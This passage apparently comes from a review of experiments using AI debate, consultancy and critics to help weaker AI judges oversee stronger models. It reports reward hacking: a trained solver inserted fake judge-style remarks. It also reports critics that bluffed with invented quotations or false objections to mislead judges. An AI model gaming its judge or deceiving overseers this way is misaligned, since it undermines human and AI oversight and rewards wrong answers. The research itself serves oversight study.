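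It is also unclear whether an assigned belief resembles a real one. The instructions told the models to keep to their assigned perspective and ignore their general knowledge, but also allowed them to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have found these instructions contradictory. A judge that is right 85% of the time without instructions and 13% of the time when assigned a false belief may be keeping that belief only because it was told to. Rahman and colleagues got a very different result when they gave their AI judges beliefs and personal backgrounds taken from the human participants. These judges reached up to 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with about 70% for GPT-4o without a persona.

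Panels of AI judges tended to follow the majority. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer after the debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven that combined different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but we can't tell from the study whether the models or the personas caused the improvement.

The smaller open models had a more basic problem, which was that their verdicts depended heavily on the order of the arguments. With no assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the right answer came first and 42% of the time when the same argument came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. A judge this sensitive to order can't be weighing the content of the arguments properly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a related failure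 in which AI judges summarise a critic's reasoning instead of engaging with it.

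## When the judge is a weaker AI model

People can't check every answer a model gives during training, so developers can use another AI model as the judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge scores a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think developers could naturally use each generation of models to judge the next, more capable one.

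An AI judge might make the same mistakes with one-sided evidence as people do, but the remedies that help people might not help it. For example, debate made people with mistaken beliefs more accurate, but it pushed some of Carro and colleagues' AI judges further towards a false belief they had been assigned.

### Debate with and without a hidden article

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate and consultancy on nine sets of questions, using AI models as both advisers and judges. The main adviser was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Much stronger models have since replaced all of them. In three sets, the advisers had an article that the judge couldn't see, as in the hidden-story experiments. In the other six, which covered subjects such as maths, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the advisers but was usually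 a weaker model.

Debate produced more accurate judgments than consultancy on all nine sets. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably easy to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time, so they also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. When the questions relied on an article hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, though giving the judge the article worked better.

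On the text questions with no hidden article, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no reliable difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Much of the benefit of debate in these experiments therefore seems to come from giving the judge information it lacked.

A judge that has the information may still fail to use what an opponent points out. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made its own logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. But missing evidence contributed to about half the mistakes in the human consultancies about hidden stories.

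### When the adviser chooses its own answer

Kenton and colleagues also studied open consultancy, by selecting from the consultancies they had already run those in which the adviser's assigned answer matched the one it gave when answering the question directly. The adviser's direct answer was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with pictures.

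The judges were about as likely to accept the adviser's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of an adviser's answers in both cases, and the adviser is right 84% of the time. The judge is then right

0.84 × 80% + 0.16 × 20% ≈ 70%

of the time, which is worse than accepting every answer. The answers it accepts are still only 84% right, because its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1. Training on this judge's approval would reward wrong answers as readily as right ones.

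When an opponent argued against the adviser, the judges rejected many more of its wrong answers but also somewhat more of its right ones. On the questions with a hidden article, where the adviser was right most often, the judges were more accurate overall without the opponent.

The judges' instructions gave them a general warning that the adviser argued for "the correct or incorrect answer". Every judge received this warning, so we can't tell whether it helped. The adviser's wrong answers were probably sincere mistakes, since it would have given the same answers even if it hadn't had to persuade anyone. A judge can't correct a sincere mistake just by asking what the adviser is hiding.

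### Labelling a stronger model's answers

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a judge label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong. Developers could use such labels as rewards in training. The answers were solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test.

The judge always saw the problem and the adviser's answer. In one condition, it saw nothing else. In consultancy, it also read two speeches in which the adviser defended the answer. In debate, it also read speeches from the adviser and a critic, which was another copy of the adviser's model. Elasky and colleagues call this debate even though the critic could agree with the answer and neither model had to defend a position it thought was wrong.

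They scored the labels with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong answers. If 74% of the answers were right, a judge that approved everything would score 74% on accuracy but only 43% on macro-F1.

The table shows results for five pairs of models. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had worked through the problem itself, with consultancy listed first and debate second.

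| Adviser and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in points | Correct verdicts the judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% and 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% and 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
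| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped three of the five judges, mainly by making them better at identifying wrong answers. For instance, the critic might give an input that would make a program fail, and the judge could then test it. Claude Opus 4.5 instead tended to reject right answers to puzzles it couldn't solve. Seeing the critic's opening statement raised its approval rate by 33 percentage points for right answers, but also by 8.5 points for wrong ones.

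Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can from the answer alone, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, but this wasn't enough for debate to help in two of them. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge did less checking of its own once a critic was involved.

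Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the study can't show whether either failure alone would make debate fail. With only five pairs, the rule could also be a coincidence, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

A critic that can't spot a wrong answer is little help, even when it can see everything. In a pilot debate about a maths problem, an adviser wrongly claimed that the answer was 300 sweets. The critic called the reasoning "logically sound" and approved the answer.

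The critic's opening statement provided all the benefit, and adding the later speeches changed few verdicts. This agrees with the earlier finding that an AI judge gained little from rebuttals once it had read a case for each answer.

A second adviser who didn't examine the first one's answer was not an effective substitute for a critic. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues had two advisers each write and defend their own solution. The larger judge's macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points, which was not significant, and the smaller judge's fell by 5.6 points (p = 0.003). This setup differs from the double consultancy in the story experiments because the advisers could choose the same answer and neither had to argue against the other's.

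The advisers and critics in these experiments argued for what they believed, so the results don't show how well a judge copes with an adviser who is trying to mislead it. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was also within 3 points of the critic's, so using the critic's labels directly would have worked about as well. A judge that checks claims would be more valuable if the critic couldn't be trusted.

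### A stronger judge and less sceptical instructions

Elasky and colleagues gave their judges sceptical instructions, telling them to treat the adviser's defence as biased, work through an example themselves and find a specific failure before rejecting an answer, but to lean towards approval when in doubt. They then removed all four instructions for the largest Qwen adviser's programming answers. Separately, they replaced the judge with a copy of the adviser's own model. The table shows macro-F1 as a percentage.

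| What the judge sees besides the problem | Smaller judge, sceptical instructions | Smaller judge, simpler instructions | Larger judge, sceptical instructions | Larger judge, simpler instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
| The answer and the adviser's defence | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| The answer and the critic's opening statement | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
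| The answer and the full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 83.9 |

With the smaller judge, removing the sceptical instructions cut the advantage of debate over consultancy from 14 points to about 7. The instructions seem to have made this judge reject right answers when it had no critic to consult. Elasky and colleagues also examined some debates in which the judge had rejected an answer that both the adviser and the critic considered right, and found that the judge had often invented a counterexample, sometimes with arithmetic mistakes.

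Making the judge more suspicious in general can therefore make it worse. But this test doesn't isolate the effect of a warning, because the researchers removed all four instructions together. Removing them lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because it then gave more verdicts in an unreadable format.

A stronger judge reduced the advantage of debate even more, to 3.3 points with the sceptical instructions and 1.9 points (not statistically significant) without them. A judge as capable as the adviser can find many of the flaws itself, so it needs a critic less. The overseer of a much more capable AI system would not be able to find as many.

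The measured value of debate also depends on whether the answer key is correct. Two of the same researchers ran an earlier experiment on a programming test called BigCodeBench. After debate, judges approved 90% of the answers marked wrong by the test, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. But many of these answers may have been right. One faulty question required a program to save three files under the same name, which no real file system allows. Elasky and colleagues later found at least one problem with the instructions or tests for 57% of the questions.

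### Training a model against its judge

A judge that labels most answers correctly may still be a poor basis for training, because training in effect searches a large pool of possible answers for those that convince the judge. The model may learn to make more of the mistakes that the judge misses. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve maths problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. In one arrangement, the judge saw only the solver's work. In the other, it also saw an objection from the same model acting as a critic. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that were in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers knew the right answers but didn't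 use them in either arrangement.

Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert remarks written to look like the judge's. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained such remarks. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With the critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic. Training with the answer key instead of a judge reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

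Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the 2-point gain. Without an answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training before accuracy fell. But some of this stability might come from slower learning, because the researchers used a learning rate four times lower with the critic and trained the solver on only half of each batch.

The critic was also an advocate, because it was rewarded for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong. Early in training it often conceded that an answer was right, so its decision to object was informative. Late in training it rarely conceded, even when instructed to confirm correct answers, so the judge could learn little from the fact that it had objected.

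In preliminary experiments, the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for longer text. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words, although a short limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. They think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge. They also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections, although the solver became more accurate.

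Kenton and colleagues found that letting the solver reply to the critic made no difference with their normal judge, but helped when the judge was too weak to check the critic's claims. They weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than fifty words. The critic then often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solver's work. Allowing a reply made the weakened judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. A judge may therefore need to hear a reply only when it can't check the opponent's first statement.

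Kenton and colleagues also used the answer key to train critics in two other ways. A critic rewarded for identifying wrong answers learned to do so well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly. Finding the flaw was therefore easier than getting this judge to accept it.

### Spotting a missing line or fact

None of these experiments measures whether an AI judge notices that someone has left something out. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this. Models received a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code.

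The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% on a score that penalises both overlooking missing lines and listing lines that aren't missing. It scored 95.4% on number sequences but only 30.9% on code. The task was much easier when the researchers added lines instead of removing them, with three models scoring about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. These are 2025 models, and current ones may do much better.

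Putting a marker in place of each missing line improved scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that gaps are hard for a model's attention mechanism, which relates pieces of text to one another, because a gap contains no text to attend to.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that compare a doctor's note with a transcript of the consultation. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a good note and a copy containing one error. The copy left out a fact in 298 pairs and contained something added or altered in the other 202.

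Fox and colleagues tried eight versions of the judge. The versions scored the flawed note below the good one 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was added or altered material, but only 50% to 63% of the time when the flaw was a missing fact. Guessing would achieve 50%. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so this weakness may be particular to AI judges.

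Rewording the instructions and combining several verdicts didn't solve the problem. Having the judge list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped, but it still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version detected 24.6% of them and raised false alarms on 2.7% of good notes. Another detected 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. The lead author works at the company Composo, and the physician who checked many of the results was also an author, so an independent replication would be useful.

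The successful method resembles naming a missing branch on the car diagram. These models struggle to tell whether anything is missing from a note, but they can much more easily check whether it mentions the allergy. The judge could make its list only because it had the full transcript, which a judge who hears from a single adviser usually lacks.

### Allowing for evidence that the judge can't see

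Spotting an omission is different from adjusting a belief to allow for it. Participants in Enke's number task knew that numbers were missing, but many still didn't adjust for them. A model could likewise notice every gap and then answer as if the visible evidence were complete. It could also fail to find a missing line in a poem but adjust correctly when it knows that evidence is missing.

A non-exhaustive search found no studies that test this adjustment in language models. In such a study, researchers would tell a model how a source with something to gain had selected its evidence, then compare the model's answer with the correct one. They could use Enke's task or the urn experiment by Farina and colleagues, because the correct adjustment is known in both.

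*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) comes fairly close to testing how language models judge one-sided evidence. It reports that incomplete evidence slightly raised models' confidence, much as complete evidence did. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because part of a sound body of evidence should usually raise confidence somewhat. The incomplete evidence also didn't come from a source trying to persuade the models, so they didn't have to correct for a slanted selection.

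*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that most of 14 models, after reading true information, often accepted rumours that the information didn't establish. Review by an AI judge often failed to correct this. The models drew conclusions that the visible evidence didn't support, which can happen even when nobody has hidden anything.

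AI judges sometimes treat a missing answer as a bad sign. In one consultancy from the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the adviser claimed that an AI system first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asked which program had won, whom it had beaten and where this was recorded. The adviser eventually named a program but no opponent or source. The judge rejected the claim, citing the adviser's evasiveness as one reason. It may also have known about later victories by the program AlphaGo, so we can't tell how much the evasive replies affected its verdict.
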